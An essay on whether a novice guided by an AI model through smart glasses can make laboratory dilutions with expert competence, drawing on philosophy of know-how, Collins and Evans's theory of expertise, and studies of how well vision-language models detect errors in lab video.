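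One of Carter and Czarnecki's examples resembles the case of a novice working at the bench with a model. Jens paints landscapes but has trouble telling reds from greens, so he wears glasses with software that identifies colours. Anna, another painter, identifies them by eye. Carter and Czarnecki say that if the two painters are otherwise alike, Jens knows how to paint a landscape just as Anna does, and that his ability is based partly on his glasses.

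But Jens does almost everything else himself. He finds the view, chooses the brushes and mixes the paint, and the glasses supply one judgement that he cannot make reliably. The novice, by contrast, may not know the order of the steps, the pipette settings, the signs of a bad tip or when to start again. The principle doesn't limit how much a tool may supply. If a novice reliably makes good dilutions while wearing the glasses, and we would call the same ability know-how in someone without the glasses, the novice knows how to make dilutions.

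Andrada (2022), in *Extending knowledge-how*, objects that this account fails to separate extended know-how from outsourcing, in which a person hands the cognitive work to something else. She argues that the difference depends on whether the combined ability is self-regulated, and finds it unsatisfactory to draw the line by how tasks are divided between person and tool. At the bench, self-regulation plausibly means that the novice monitors the work with the model and changes it when necessary. For example, the novice might ask the model to stay quiet while the plunger is moving, or stop relying on its count of the tubes when half the rack is out of view. A novice who only follows instructions leaves this regulation to the model.

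People may slip into that role easily. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those by students with help from a human expert, but monitored and regulated their own work much less. Writing an essay differs from handling liquids, where a dripping tip may remind people to pay attention. Still, the study gives a reason not to judge people's self-regulation by the quality of what they produce.

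Zhang (2023), in *Practical knowledge without practical expertise*, argues that outsourced know-how is still know-how. A man with a stomach ache knows how to cure it if he knows how to get treatment at a hospital and the doctors there can treat him. He does not need to use hospitals often or prefer them to other remedies. If his disease were unknown to medicine, he would not know how to cure it, even if he asked for help in the same way. Zhang does not count him as an expert. Similarly, a chess beginner who can get a master to play Kasparov may know how to have Kasparov beaten, but does not know how to beat him.

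On this account, a novice with a good model can know how to make the dilutions without having a trained scientist's expertise. But Zhang also requires the helper to know how to do the same task, and a model without hands cannot pipette. In Zhang's example, someone who builds a kite from instructions on a website draws on expertise that is available in society and need not belong to any individual mind. The novice may meet the requirement in the same way, by drawing through the model on the expertise of people who can pipette. This would support the performance claim if the results were good enough, but not the claim that the novice has become a contributory expert.

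### Know-how that belongs to two

Know-how might also belong to the novice and the model jointly. In *Group Know-How*, Palermos and Tollefsen (2018) argue that a group's know-how, as in a tango or a team sport, cannot always be reduced to what each member knows how to do. They consider two explanations, joint intentions and distributed cognition. The first requires the novice and the model to intend the dilutions together, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. The second doesn't require shared intentions, but it returns to the view that the pair is the competent unit. Neither explanation makes the know-how the novice's own.

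*Joint know-how* (Birch, 2018) gives more detailed conditions, using the example of two brothers rowing a boat together. Each must know how to do his own part while deliberately making it easy for the other to predict and follow. Each must also know how to monitor the other and adjust in time to prevent failure. Neither has to be able to do the other's part, so the conditions can apply to a model that cannot pipette and a novice who cannot diagnose problems.

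Birch also imagines a person who defuses a bomb by cutting the right wires while an expert gives detailed instructions by phone. The person succeeds but shows no know-how beyond knowing how to cut a wire. A novice following instructions through an earpiece is in nearly the same position, so the example counts against the view that the model extends the novice's know-how. It doesn't rule out joint know-how, because Birch allows that one partner may need instruction from the other. If the expert counts as a partner rather than outside help, the two might jointly know how to defuse a bomb.

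A novice and a model could meet some of Birch's conditions with simple habits. The model can name the next tube before the novice reaches for it, and the novice can avoid blocking the camera and announce when a step is finished. Adjusting to each other's mistakes is harder. Birch considers two rowers, one of whom sets the pace while the other does all the adjusting, and denies that they know how to row together. They would succeed only while circumstances didn't expose how fragile the arrangement was. The model does better than the rower who sets the pace, because it watches the novice and reacts. But if it miscounts and names tube seven when tube six is next, an obedient novice will fill tube seven.

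The pair could improve with practice. Birch thinks partners build joint know-how in small steps from things they can already do. Beginner rowers, for example, might practise raising and lowering their oars in time before attempting a full stroke. The novice and the model could start by moving plain water between two tubes. Failing Birch's conditions may not settle the question, though, because Habgood-Coote (2022) argues in *Collective practical knowledge is a fragmented interrogative capacity* that Birch's account and Palermos and Tollefsen's both focus on too narrow a set of cases.

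### Trusting a model that can be wrong

The extended-mind view has the most trouble with the model's mistakes. Automatic trust helps a tool count as part of its user, but a competent person notices when a tool is wrong. When a pipette draws up too little, for example, a scientist may see that the liquid sits low in the tip and stop using the pipette. If the novice examines every remark before acting on it, the model looks like an outside adviser. There is a stronger case for counting the model as part of the novice when the novice acts on every remark at once, but then nobody catches the model's errors.

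Some philosophers would say that the trusting novice lacks know-how. Pritchard (2019) describes a view on which know-how involves success due mainly to the person's own cognitive ability, and accepting good advice takes little ability if one would have accepted bad advice just as readily. Carter has since made his own account stricter. According to *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How* (Robertson 2024), he now requires a person who shows know-how to have a certain grasp of how their action works. Robertson argues that Carter has not dealt with the worry that this excludes less sophisticated agents. Andrada would apply the requirement to all know-how and thinks young children can still meet it. A novice who releases the plunger slowly only because the model said to might not meet it.

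Telling the novice to check everything is not a solution, because when the model is usually right, even occasional misplaced doubts can do more damage than the errors they prevent. Suppose a series takes 60 instructions, the model gets one in 100 wrong, and any wrong action spoils the series. If the errors are independent, a novice who always obeys gets about 55% of series right. A novice who catches half of the wrong instructions and never doubts a correct one gets about 74% right. One who catches half but also overrules one correct instruction in 50 gets only about 22% right.

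People deal with a similar problem in their own memories, which they believe without inspection until something seems wrong. Clark's condition requires only that a user not *usually* scrutinise what the tool supplies, so the novice could trust the model by default and stop at a warning sign. Some signs take almost no training to notice. If each tube should contain less dye than the one before, a fifth tube darker than the fourth means that someone has made a mistake, whatever the model's output. But a novice may not have the experience to notice that a tip has released its liquid too quickly, and the colours may still fade in the right order after that error.

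The novice can also do some of the checking in advance. Zhang's patient cannot assess a treatment as a doctor would, but can look at a doctor's track record and qualifications. Similarly, a novice could make practice dilutions with known correct readings, see how often the model's advice leads to good results, and then rely on that advice for similar work. This gives the novice a reason to trust the model without scrutinizing every remark, but it offers little protection when the task changes.

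The design of the glasses could also help. Philosophers often call a well-integrated tool transparent, meaning that its user stops noticing it and attends to the work. Andrada's *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* challenges some of the assumptions behind this description. Wheeler considers both transparency and its opposite, intrusion, and finds a design problem in smart machines tightly coupled to their users. The glasses might present routine remarks unobtrusively and interrupt the novice when the model's confidence is low, for instance with a prompt to check whether a tube is really empty. This would not help when the model is wrong with high confidence.

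The glasses are therefore most likely to extend the abilities of someone who already has some. A trained scientist could use them as Jens uses his, for a judgement or two in work they can otherwise direct and correct. A complete novice gets good results only while the advice is good. As the novice learns to recognise warning signs, it becomes more plausible to call the model an extension of the novice, but the novice also depends on it less.

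## The view that the model is a coach and the novice a learner

The most ordinary description of the arrangement is that the model coaches and the novice learns. On this view, there is no expert at the bench at first. The novice does the work badly, the model comments on it, and the novice improves with practice. Any resulting competence belongs to the novice, though the model helped the novice acquire it, as a piano teacher helps a student learn to play.

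The model is a coach only while the novice is learning. If it names every tube and reports every bubble before the novice has looked for one, it is directing the work, much as satellite navigation directs a driver. People can follow such directions for years without learning the way. A coach sometimes lets a mistake happen and then asks the learner to find it. The same model could do either, so whether it is a coach depends on how people set it up and use it.

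### Coaches who never played

The model has never held a pipette, but it may still be able to coach, since some sports coaches never played their sport. Collins and Evans class these coaches as special interactional experts, along with sociologists and senior journalists who have learned a field's language without doing its work. Such people know more than a list of facts, because Collins and Evans treat language as a practice in its own right, full of tacit knowledge that people pick up by talking with practitioners.

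Talk also matters to the learner. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, points out that people usually hear a lot of talk while they learn a practical skill, and that it teaches them how to see the work as well as how to do it. He mentions the idealised story of Japanese painting masters who never speak to their apprentices, but thinks even those apprentices would learn faster if their masters talked.

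An argument from 2000, which Collins and Evans reprint in part, illustrates how far a fluent outsider can get. Collins told Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, that the project needed more basic research on noise before it could build four-kilometre detectors with confidence. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down far enough, and that making the instrument 100 times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detectors would need to get enough light, and it had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration could add noise, though he thought this would be a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had based his case on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he understood them well enough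 to come up with the question about power recycling himself.

Collins did not conclude that he should have a say in the design. The decision remained with Barish, who had to act on it and take responsibility for it. This reasonably describes what a coach who never played can do for a player, but it fits a novice at the bench less well. Barish could judge whether power recycling mattered, whereas the novice often cannot tell a good question from a bad one. The model's mistakes may also end up in the tubes, while any that Collins made would have stayed in the conversation.

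The scheme also leaves out much of what makes someone a good coach. In their 2016 paper, Collins and colleagues list the ways people can contribute to technical decisions, with no separate entry for coaching. The omission is understandable in a paper about decisions, but someone can know a field's language thoroughly and still teach badly. *Rethinking Expertise*, the 2007 book by Collins and Evans, comes closer to covering coaching. A reader's notes on it, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), record two dispositions, interactive ability and reflective ability, that turn latent interactional expertise into expertise a person uses.

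Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, suggested that interactional experts might have special skills in talking about other people's expertise and translating between communities. Collins and Evans call this a reasonable line of inquiry but keep it separate from the basic idea of interactional expertise. These skills can hardly be separated from a coach's expertise, because a remark such as "Your technique is inconsistent" may be expert but of no use to a novice who does not know which part of the technique to change.

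Selinger and Mix also complain that Collins's category is too broad, because it treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators alike. Adding language models would make it broader still, which raises the question of whether a model meets the standard that Collins and Evans set for people.

### Whether reading can produce a coach

The notes on *Rethinking Expertise* describe several levels below interactional expertise. "Beer-mat knowledge" is short enough to fit on a beer mat, such as the rule for moving a bishop, and does not make anyone a chess player. Popular understanding goes deeper but is suitable only for settled science. Primary source knowledge comes from a field's own literature and may miss what matters to the people who work in it. A model trained mainly on text, however much of it, seems to belong at this level.

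Reading scientific papers without knowing which ones experts take seriously can be dangerous. An abstract by Martin Weinel, on Cardiff University's list of publications, describes how Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, read some papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and then barred the public health service from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The papers were real, but Mbeki mistook the claims of a few mavericks for a serious scientific dispute. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection that models never learned from experts what not to read, but accept that models will usually give the mainstream answer in technical fields, because mainstream views dominate the internet.

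Collins and Evans suggest several checks on anyone who claims interactional expertise, including whether the person could pass as a practitioner under questioning, how long they have spent in conversation with the field's core group, and whether they can recognise credible publications without a formal explanation. A model might do well under questioning about dilutions but would score close to zero on time spent in conversation. Collins and Evans use the checks to keep out people who feel strongly about a subject but do not understand it, and did not have in mind a system that answers well without having met anyone in the field.

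Testing a model's fluency bears on Collins and Evans's conjecture that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner, which they call the strong interactional hypothesis and describe as hard to prove or disprove. A person who fails the test may have had too little exposure to the language, and a person who passes may have picked up some of the practice along the way. A model that passes can't have picked up the practice, at least for pipetting. But the hypothesis concerns people who learn by talking with practitioners, so the model's success would be evidence that reading can produce the same fluency, which Collins and Evans did not propose.

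Some philosophers doubted that anything without a body could become fluent in any language. Selinger and Mix say that Collins misunderstands embodiment, and in a later exchange, which Cardiff University summarises, Selinger challenges him to show how a disembodied entity could do it. Language models now seem to meet that challenge, though they still depend on bodies, because people with bodies wrote what the models learned from. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) had already applied the separation principle to bodies, arguing that a community needs them to develop its language but an individual can learn the language without them.

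Collins is not optimistic about models. In his 2024 paper, he argues that their main problem is a lack of socialisation, which consciousness would not cure. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has access to the whole internet but no family. The child would form no stable picture of the world, because the internet contains every opinion and nobody would be there to narrow them down. Developers have people rank a model's answers and then train the model on the rankings, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. If he is right about its value, experienced technicians who ranked a model's advice on pipetting would pass on more of what a coach needs than people who had never seen a laboratory.

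Collins and Thorne also think that when a model begins to correctly answer a question it used to get wrong, the usual reason is that people have since written the answer down. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a puzzle in which survivors of an apocalypse play a game show with a car behind one door and goats behind the others. All 20 gave the standard advice for winning the car. Collins and Thorne also had ten usable replies from people, who all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They expected models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, once people had discussed it. Their explanation is hard to test, because they can attribute a failure to a lack of understanding and a later success to the published discussion.

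*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts such failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where models get their information. Three of the 13 are failures of reflexivity. According to Collins and Thorne, language models, unlike people, do not assess their own expertise before they claim to know something. This would be a serious fault in a coach, because a coach who says "I can't tell from here, how did it feel?" is more useful to a beginner than one who always has an answer.

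Models may also have more than primary source knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which is internal structure that has a meaning and operates systematically. Davies denied that neural networks have it. Budding and Collins could both be right, because a model might have well-organised internal knowledge of how dilutions go wrong without ever having belonged to a laboratory. The internal knowledge probably matters more for coaching a beginner in settled work.

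The camera may help too, though a view of the bench is not enough by itself. Another abstract on Cardiff University's list describes three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. They were often physically close to the steelmaking, and Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied them, concludes that this undoubtedly makes interactional expertise easier to acquire. Unlike the interpreters, who remembered what they had seen, a model that starts each session afresh can't build up years of experience from watching the bench.

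### Expertise from another field

People also bring skills from one field to another. Directors of large scientific projects make technical decisions in sciences to which they have never contributed research, and the scientists have to respect those decisions. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) interview two such directors about this puzzle and conclude that the directors rely on interactional expertise and on referred expertise, meaning expertise gained in one field and applied in another.

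Gary Sanders had wanted to be an experimental particle physicist since he was eight, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview* records that Barish became director of LIGO in 1994 and brought him in as project manager. Sanders later managed the Thirty Meter Telescope project for nearly 17 years. CERN Courier quotes his view that running large science facilities efficiently takes experience and skills that research scientists do not usually have.

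In 2016, Collins and colleagues divided referred expertise into two kinds. *Technical referred expertise* is knowledge of one science put to work in another, such as high-energy physics in gravitational-wave physics. It requires at least interactional expertise in the new field, because the person has to fit the two sciences together. *Referred discrimination* is skill in judging people. A manager who has worked with scientists before knows that those who champion an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that nobody else's will work. The manager can discount such claims in a new field without understanding its technical content.

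Models now contribute new results to mathematics. Much of a mathematician's work is writing arguments and checking them, which a model can do without a person to do handwork. So the argument that a model has no expertise to refer, because it has never practised anything, does not hold for models in general.

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is a "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They accept that machines may make valuable contributions to such sciences. Mathematics does have strict rules for what counts as a proof, but choosing a promising approach is much less rule-bound. There is also a risk of calling a field hypernormal only after a machine has succeeded in it, which would protect the theory from any evidence. New theorems also count directly against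 Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail when a question is not already under discussion in the written record, because no one had written the proofs down.

Some of this ability is useful at the bench. Suppose each tube of dye should be half as strong as the one before, but the novice carries over 10% too much liquid every time. The first five readings will be too high by about 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 26%. If instead the original dye was 10% too strong, every reading will be 10% too high. A model can use the readings alone to distinguish these mistakes and advise the novice accordingly. If it also knows which mistakes people commonly make with pipettes, it meets the conditions for technical referred expertise, though its mathematical ability doesn't help it explain how the plunger should feel.

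A wider definition of referred expertise would credit the model with a little more expertise. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in Physics World describes referred expertise as the general lessons about science learned by studying one part of it in detail, and says that most scientists would strongly defend its value. One such lesson is to change only one thing at a time, and a good coach would pass it on.

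The novice may also have expertise from another field to refer. A jeweller has steady hands and is used to small tools, and the model could supply the laboratory language that connects this skill to pipetting. Someone who has used models for years in accountancy may know that a model can sound just as confident when it is wrong. This is close to referred discrimination, although Collins and colleagues had judgements about scientists in mind, and it would help the novice judge when to doubt the model's advice, which most novices can't do.

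The table places the model and the novice in the main roles that Collins and colleagues describe, including two that need no knowledge of the field.

| Role | The model | The novice |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory expertise | None in handwork | None at first, but can acquire it |
| Special interactional expertise | Plausible for settled work | Very little at first |
| Technical referred expertise | Mathematics and statistics | Manual skill from another trade, once the novice knows the laboratory's language |
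| Referred discrimination | Little use for it with one novice and no rival experts | Experience of how models go wrong in other work |
| Deliverables | Calculations for someone who can use them | Finished tubes for a scientist who ordered them |
| Support | Keeping time and records | Charging the glasses and clearing the bench |

### Who has to understand whom

Deliverables are specialist services, such as literature reviews, that experts bring in from outside. The experts are responsible for fitting the result into their own work. If the two sides need any shared understanding, Collins and colleagues expect the receiving experts to provide it. Support, such as heating fuel delivery, requires even less from the supplier.

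Neither role describes what the model does for the novice. When a trained scientist asks a model for a calculation, the model supplies the result, and the scientist will notice if it answers the wrong question. A novice who receives the same number may not know whether it suits the task, so the model also has to work out what the novice needs and explain how to use it. The model therefore needs more expertise to help a novice than to help a scientist. But if a scientist orders a set of tubes from the model and the novice, the two together become a supplier, and the scientist decides whether the tubes suit the purpose.

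Collins and Evans connect these roles with two kinds of division of labour. In a complex division of labour, people can coordinate only if they understand one another's practical work. In a simple one they don't need to, because each performs a fixed action. Collins and Thorne illustrate the difference with salutes and greetings. Anyone who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted, but a greeting has to change with the occasion, and the same words in the wrong setting may seem like a joke or an insult.

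The model's part of the work is complex, but the novice's is simple when things go well. Much of what the novice does seems routine. "Press to the first stop" calls for the same movement every time, and a novice can follow the instruction without knowing how the model arrived at it. The model has to choose words that this particular novice will understand and give them when the novice can act on them. A remark that helped on Monday may be a distraction by Thursday.

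Following the model stops being simple when something unexpected happens. If the model identifies tube six as empty and the novice can see liquid in it, the novice has to consider how the mistake could have happened. Perhaps a hand was blocking the camera, or the tube was catching the light. Considering such causes requires some understanding of the model's side of the work. Collins and Evans remark that attempts to coordinate people through fixed actions alone succeed much less often than people used to think. This is a reason to teach novices how the model sees as well as how to follow it.

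Live video weakens one of the rules in the scheme. Collins and colleagues say that a voter can appoint a proxy but an expert cannot, unless the proxy is equally expert, because an expert has to keep responding to the details of changing circumstances. A novice working from a written protocol is a poor proxy for this reason. Live video lets the model respond to those details as they change. The novice can then stand in for a more capable worker as long as the details that matter are visible, but the rule still applies when they have to be felt.

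### Belonging to a community and getting results

Collins has a more basic reason for denying that the pair is an expert. In the 2018 paper, he defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into an expert community, and he treats acquiring an expertise and joining the group as the same thing. He rejects definitions based on being right, being effective or completing 10,000 hours of practice. Experts constantly disagree, so anyone who defines them as the people who are right has to settle their disagreements before identifying them. On his definition, two physicists who contradict each other can both be experts, alchemists were experts in alchemy, and astrologers are experts in astrology.

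The definition needs a limit, since people can belong to all sorts of groups. Collins gives the example of wearing brown shoes, which is not an expertise because anyone can do it without socialisation. His test is whether an outsider could pretend to be an insider under questioning, as he did among the gravitational-wave physicists. In a second test of this kind, he did nearly as well as a panel from the field and clearly better than physicists from other fields.

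A novice with an earpiece might do well in a test of this kind, because the model could supply the answers. The same pair might also pass at the bench, and so perform like an expert in both talk and practice, though neither member had joined a laboratory. Collins could fairly reply that the test is only a way of detecting socialisation, and that a student who passes an examination with an earpiece has not learned the subject. This reply is convincing about the novice but less so about the pair, because the pair would have the earpiece at work as well as in the examination.

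Collins's objection to defining expertise by results is strongest when people cannot agree on the right result, but scientists agree on how much dye should be in a tube, and a plate reader can measure it. His own definition also has the awkward consequence that an astrologer whose predictions fail is an expert, while a pair that makes perfect dilutions every day is not. The definition is more useful when the measurement is in doubt, because people who have worked in a laboratory know whose readings to trust. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins and Evans's categories work when one specialty is clearly relevant and less well when several compete, which would make the dye exercise an easy case.

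Communities also change which skills they count as special. Collins notes that driving was an esoteric skill when cars were new and that nearly everyone has it now. If models coached large numbers of people through simple laboratory work, pipetting could become common too. The new pipetters would still be outsiders to science, but it would make less and less sense to call pipetting a scientist's skill.

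Collins and Evans now think that the larger part of nearly all expertise is interactional, which seems to help the case for counting the model and the novice as one expert a good deal. If a model has that part, it brings most of what a trained scientist has, and the novice needs to add only the remainder. Collins's comments on biology also support this case. Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as their example of a hypernormal science, and in 2024 Collins named it as a field in which computers threaten to surpass people, because the work involves huge numbers of variations on procedures that everyone accepts. So Collins, the critic most doubtful about models in general, is unusually favorable about them in one of the fields where novices might use them.

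But Collins and Evans give language the larger share because, they say, fluency provides the framework and direction within which a person acquires practical ability. They are describing one person who talks, practises and gradually connects the two. When the model has the fluency and the novice does the practice, something has to connect them. We can also infer little about the result from the size of the shares, since someone who knows nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number still cannot make the call. Collins and Thorne add that even hypernormal science rests on tacit knowledge. They think people manage its routine parts by making themselves act like machines, repeating a movement in exactly the same way each time, which a beginner cannot yet do with a pipette.

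## What can pass between the model's eyes and the novice's hands

Whether the model is part of a larger system, an extension of the novice or a coach depends on what it can notice and how soon its advice changes what the novice does. The model and the novice work in a loop. The camera records the bench, and the model works out which step the novice has reached and whether anything is wrong. It then speaks or displays an instruction, the novice acts, and the camera records the result.

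Suppose the next tube in the dye exercise needs 200 microlitres of water, but the novice has left the pipette at 100. A small window on the handle shows the setting. The model identifies the step from the row of tubes and the open bottle of water, sees that the setting is wrong, and tells the novice to turn the dial. The next image shows the dial at 200. One short sentence is enough because the novice already knows how to turn a dial and the wrong setting stays in view until someone changes it.

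The model's attempt to correct the novice can fail in three ways. The model may misread something in plain view, such as the number in the pipette's window. It may recognise a fault but be unable to describe it in words the novice can use, for instance when the plunger comes up slightly too fast. Or the novice may understand the correction but be unable to carry it out. The model also can't see some faults because no camera shows them. Contaminated water, for example, can look clean.

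### LabOS and the claim of expert performance

Groups at Stanford and Princeton worked with Nvidia to develop LabOS, which puts this loop into practice. The paper *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that display a protocol one step at a time and stream the wearer's view to a server. There, a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, receives clips of 5 to 10 seconds at four frames a second and compares the wearer's actions with a reference protocol. When they differ, the glasses show a warning and suggest a correction. In a gene-editing experiment, for example, the system could flag lapses in sterile technique and nonstandard incubation times.

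General-purpose models did poorly at this, so the team trained its own. Researchers wore glasses or action cameras during real experiments, and the team combined more than 200 of these recordings with two existing collections of laboratory video. On clips held back from training, the largest version of the model detected errors with over 90% accuracy. These clips came from the same collections as the training clips, so accuracy could be lower in a new laboratory or when a novice makes more unusual mistakes.

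The press has described a faster and more proven system than the paper does. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, when the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, the display flashes a warning before the mistake happens. But LabOS calls its model only every 5 to 10 seconds. If a fault occurs at a random moment in a ten-second clip, the clip ends five seconds later on average, and the model then has to process it. Reaching for a tube takes about a second, so the warning would usually come after the wearer had picked it up, though perhaps before any liquid went in.

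The magazine also reports that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results virtually indistinguishable from experts' in a procedure that increases the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the project, called the results "identical". The paper describes what may be the same work. An experienced researcher wore the glasses while delivering genes into human stem cells, and LabOS recorded how it was done and could then help train junior scientists. Cong and colleagues write that LabOS can coach a novice to expert-level performance, but they don't say how many trainees there were, and they give no figure for the experts and no results for junior scientists who trained without the system.

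Without those numbers, the result is weak evidence. If three trainees took part and all three succeeded, a true success rate of only 37% would still produce that outcome one time in 20. Even a high success rate wouldn't show that the junior scientists needed LabOS unless there was an unaided group for comparison, because people who already work in a laboratory may learn a new procedure in a week anyway. The junior scientists were probably not novices in the sense of having little or no hands-on experience. It is also unclear from the article whether they wore the glasses when they produced the results that Cong compared. If they didn't, the results are evidence of how well LabOS teaches people, not of how well they perform with its help.

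Cong and colleagues compared correct and incorrect preparation in two common laboratory tasks, and only correct preparation gave the expected result. This confirms that the errors LabOS looks for can ruin an experiment, but these tests did not compare people with and without the glasses. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who had no part in the project, told Scientific American that the direction was promising and that the field needed shared standards for validating such systems. Stanford University's licensing page lists the platform as a laboratory prototype.

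### How well models read a bench

The LabOS team's recordings also serve as a benchmark called LabSuperVision. Seven researchers filmed sessions that usually lasted 2 to 10 minutes, at benches, in tissue-culture rooms and beside instruments. Five experts marked when each step began and ended and labelled the errors by type, such as a breach of sterility or wrong timing. Given a video, a model either writes out the protocol that the person followed or lists what went wrong. Experts then score the answer from 0 to 5, where a 5 for errors means that the model found all of them and reported no false ones. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for protocols, and the leading models scored only about 2 for errors.

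*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger benchmark and compares models with people. It has 7,800 questions about 390 videos from a journal that publishes filmed experiments. The camera faces the scientist, so the view differs from that of glasses. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models and 15 undergraduates with no background in biomedicine, who are a fair stand-in for novices. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except for listing the steps, where the score measures how much a list overlaps with the right one.

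| Task in ExpVid | Undergraduates | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the tool | 17.5 | 53.1 |
| Name the material | 15.9 | 50.7 |
| Read a quantity | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| Identify the action | 55.5 | 80.8 |
| Put steps in order | 69.8 | 87.1 |
| List the steps shown | 31.2 | 66.9 |
| Predict the next step | 21.8 | 51.8 |
| Spot the missing step | 45.6 | 27.2 |

The undergraduates scored below the 25% that guessing among four options would give on tools and materials, probably because the wrong answers looked more familiar to them than the right ones. That makes the models' lead on those tasks hard to interpret. The last row matters more to the pair, because it shows that someone who had never worked in a laboratory was better than any of the models at noticing that a step had not happened.

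The model's knowledge of how experiments normally go may be part of the trouble. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash put the steps in the right order 86% of the time with the video and 79.6% of the time without it. In the cases they examined where the model did worse after longer reasoning, it tended to work out the most logical procedure and depart from the one shown in the video. This tendency is a problem in a model advising a novice, because novices often depart from the logical procedure.

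Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. In *CREOLab*, Goto and Hasebe (2026) tested whether models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, describe what people do or guess from the objects in view. They filmed people using tools in unusual but sensible ways, such as rolling weighing paper into a funnel, and repeated each scene with up to four irrelevant objects on the bench. The models received the objects' names and had to describe the procedure. GPT-5's average score fell from 82 out of 100 on a clear bench to 67 with four extra objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 85 to 80, which could be due to chance. Each model graded its own descriptions, so the scores are only a rough guide to which model is better.

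In one scene, a person placed a crystal in a dish and covered the dish with filter paper. GPT-5 left out the covering, and when a balance stood nearby, it added steps with the balance that nobody had performed. The results for Gemini suggest that clutter is becoming less of a problem, but movement may be harder to solve. *LabProc and Tacit* compares Claude Opus with Tacit, a video model about a thousandth of its size that uses no language. Claude Opus led by 41 percentage points at recognising the state of an experiment from a single frame, but Tacit led by 66.7% to 57.6% on clips that could be told apart only by movement. Adapting Tacit to laboratory video took 28 minutes on one chip and cost $1.30 in computing, so a model that sees the bench might get help with movement quite cheaply.

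*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes a test closer to supervising a novice. A scientist made 70 deliberate mistakes in 28 filmed experiments with a total of 421 steps, and an agent built on Gemini 2.5 compared each video with the protocol. The agent caught 74% of the mistakes, but only 41% of its warnings were correct, which means about 52 mistakes caught and 75 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 77%. A system that never gave a warning would have been right about 83% of the steps, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge such an adviser.

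Skowronek and colleagues would rather have a false alarm than miss a serious error, which makes sense for a scientist who can review the warnings and dismiss the bad ones. A novice at the bench would get a false alarm about once every six steps and often could not tell it from a real one. Repeating a step in response might do harm, for example by adding dye to the same tube twice.

The agent caught 91% of omitted steps, 53% of errors in how a step was performed and 38% of changes in order. It could flag any number of steps, while the models in ExpVid had to pick out the one that was missing, which could explain why the results for omissions look inconsistent. The agent caught fewer performance errors because it looked at only one frame a second, and quick actions fell between frames. Pressing a plunger past its first stop, for example, takes a fraction of a second, but the extra liquid stays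 in the tip for longer, so a model may be able to infer the mistake from the liquid.

### Finding words or pictures for the correction

An adviser can only pass on what someone has noticed. Transfyr, an American start-up, tries to capture the things scientists do without noticing. The New York Times (2026) describes a laboratory where scientists wear small cameras on headbands and narrate their work into microphones, while three more cameras film each workstation and sensors record data from the equipment. One visiting technician, Charlie Low, was known for getting experiments to work. The recordings showed that she let a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 because she started her timer late. She didn't know she was doing this, and the extra time improved the experiment.

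In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, and it took one sentence to pass on once somebody had noticed it. But a model that compared Low with the written protocol would have flagged the extra 30 seconds as an error, and correcting it would have made her results worse. Anna Marie Wagner, a co-founder of Transfyr, told the newspaper that even well-trained scientists vary to a "jaw-dropping" degree. If so, many departures from a protocol are harmless or even helpful, and a model needs results as well as video to identify which ones to correct.

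Brian Nosek, a replication specialist who is not involved in Transfyr, proposed testing whether such recording helps by tracking half the experiments in 50 laboratories and looking for differences in progress. Collins, whom the newspaper also interviewed, was again more hopeful about molecular biology than about less settled fields.

Recording can also produce better instructions for the novice to start from. Skowronek and colleagues had researchers film themselves and explain what they were doing, and their agent turned the recordings into written protocols. Human raters gave the protocols for ten procedures an average of 4.1 out of 5. This works largely because the researchers have already put the important points into words. Settings, timings and the order of steps can all be written down, but most of the information about how hard to press with a thumb is lost.

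When words fail, a person would demonstrate the step. A model could try to do the same by generating a short video that starts from a picture of the novice's bench and shows someone doing the step correctly. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 204 laboratory tasks, half of them single steps of about 4 seconds and half short sequences of about 12 seconds. A video lost half its score if it failed one critical requirement and all of it if it failed two. The best model overall, MiniMax H3, averaged 46 out of 100. The objects in its videos looked right nearly all the time, but the actions were often wrong or incomplete.

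A video like this could mislead a novice more than a vague sentence would, because it looks like a real demonstration and the novice has nothing to compare it with. The scoring also leaves out what the novice most needs to see. Fu and colleagues removed details such as the exact path of the hand from the instructions unless they were essential, so that models could do a task in any valid way. A video could therefore get full marks for showing the correct hand pick up the correct pipette and fill the correct tube, without showing how gently to release the plunger. Real footage of an expert would be safer for a standard movement, though it would show someone else's bench.

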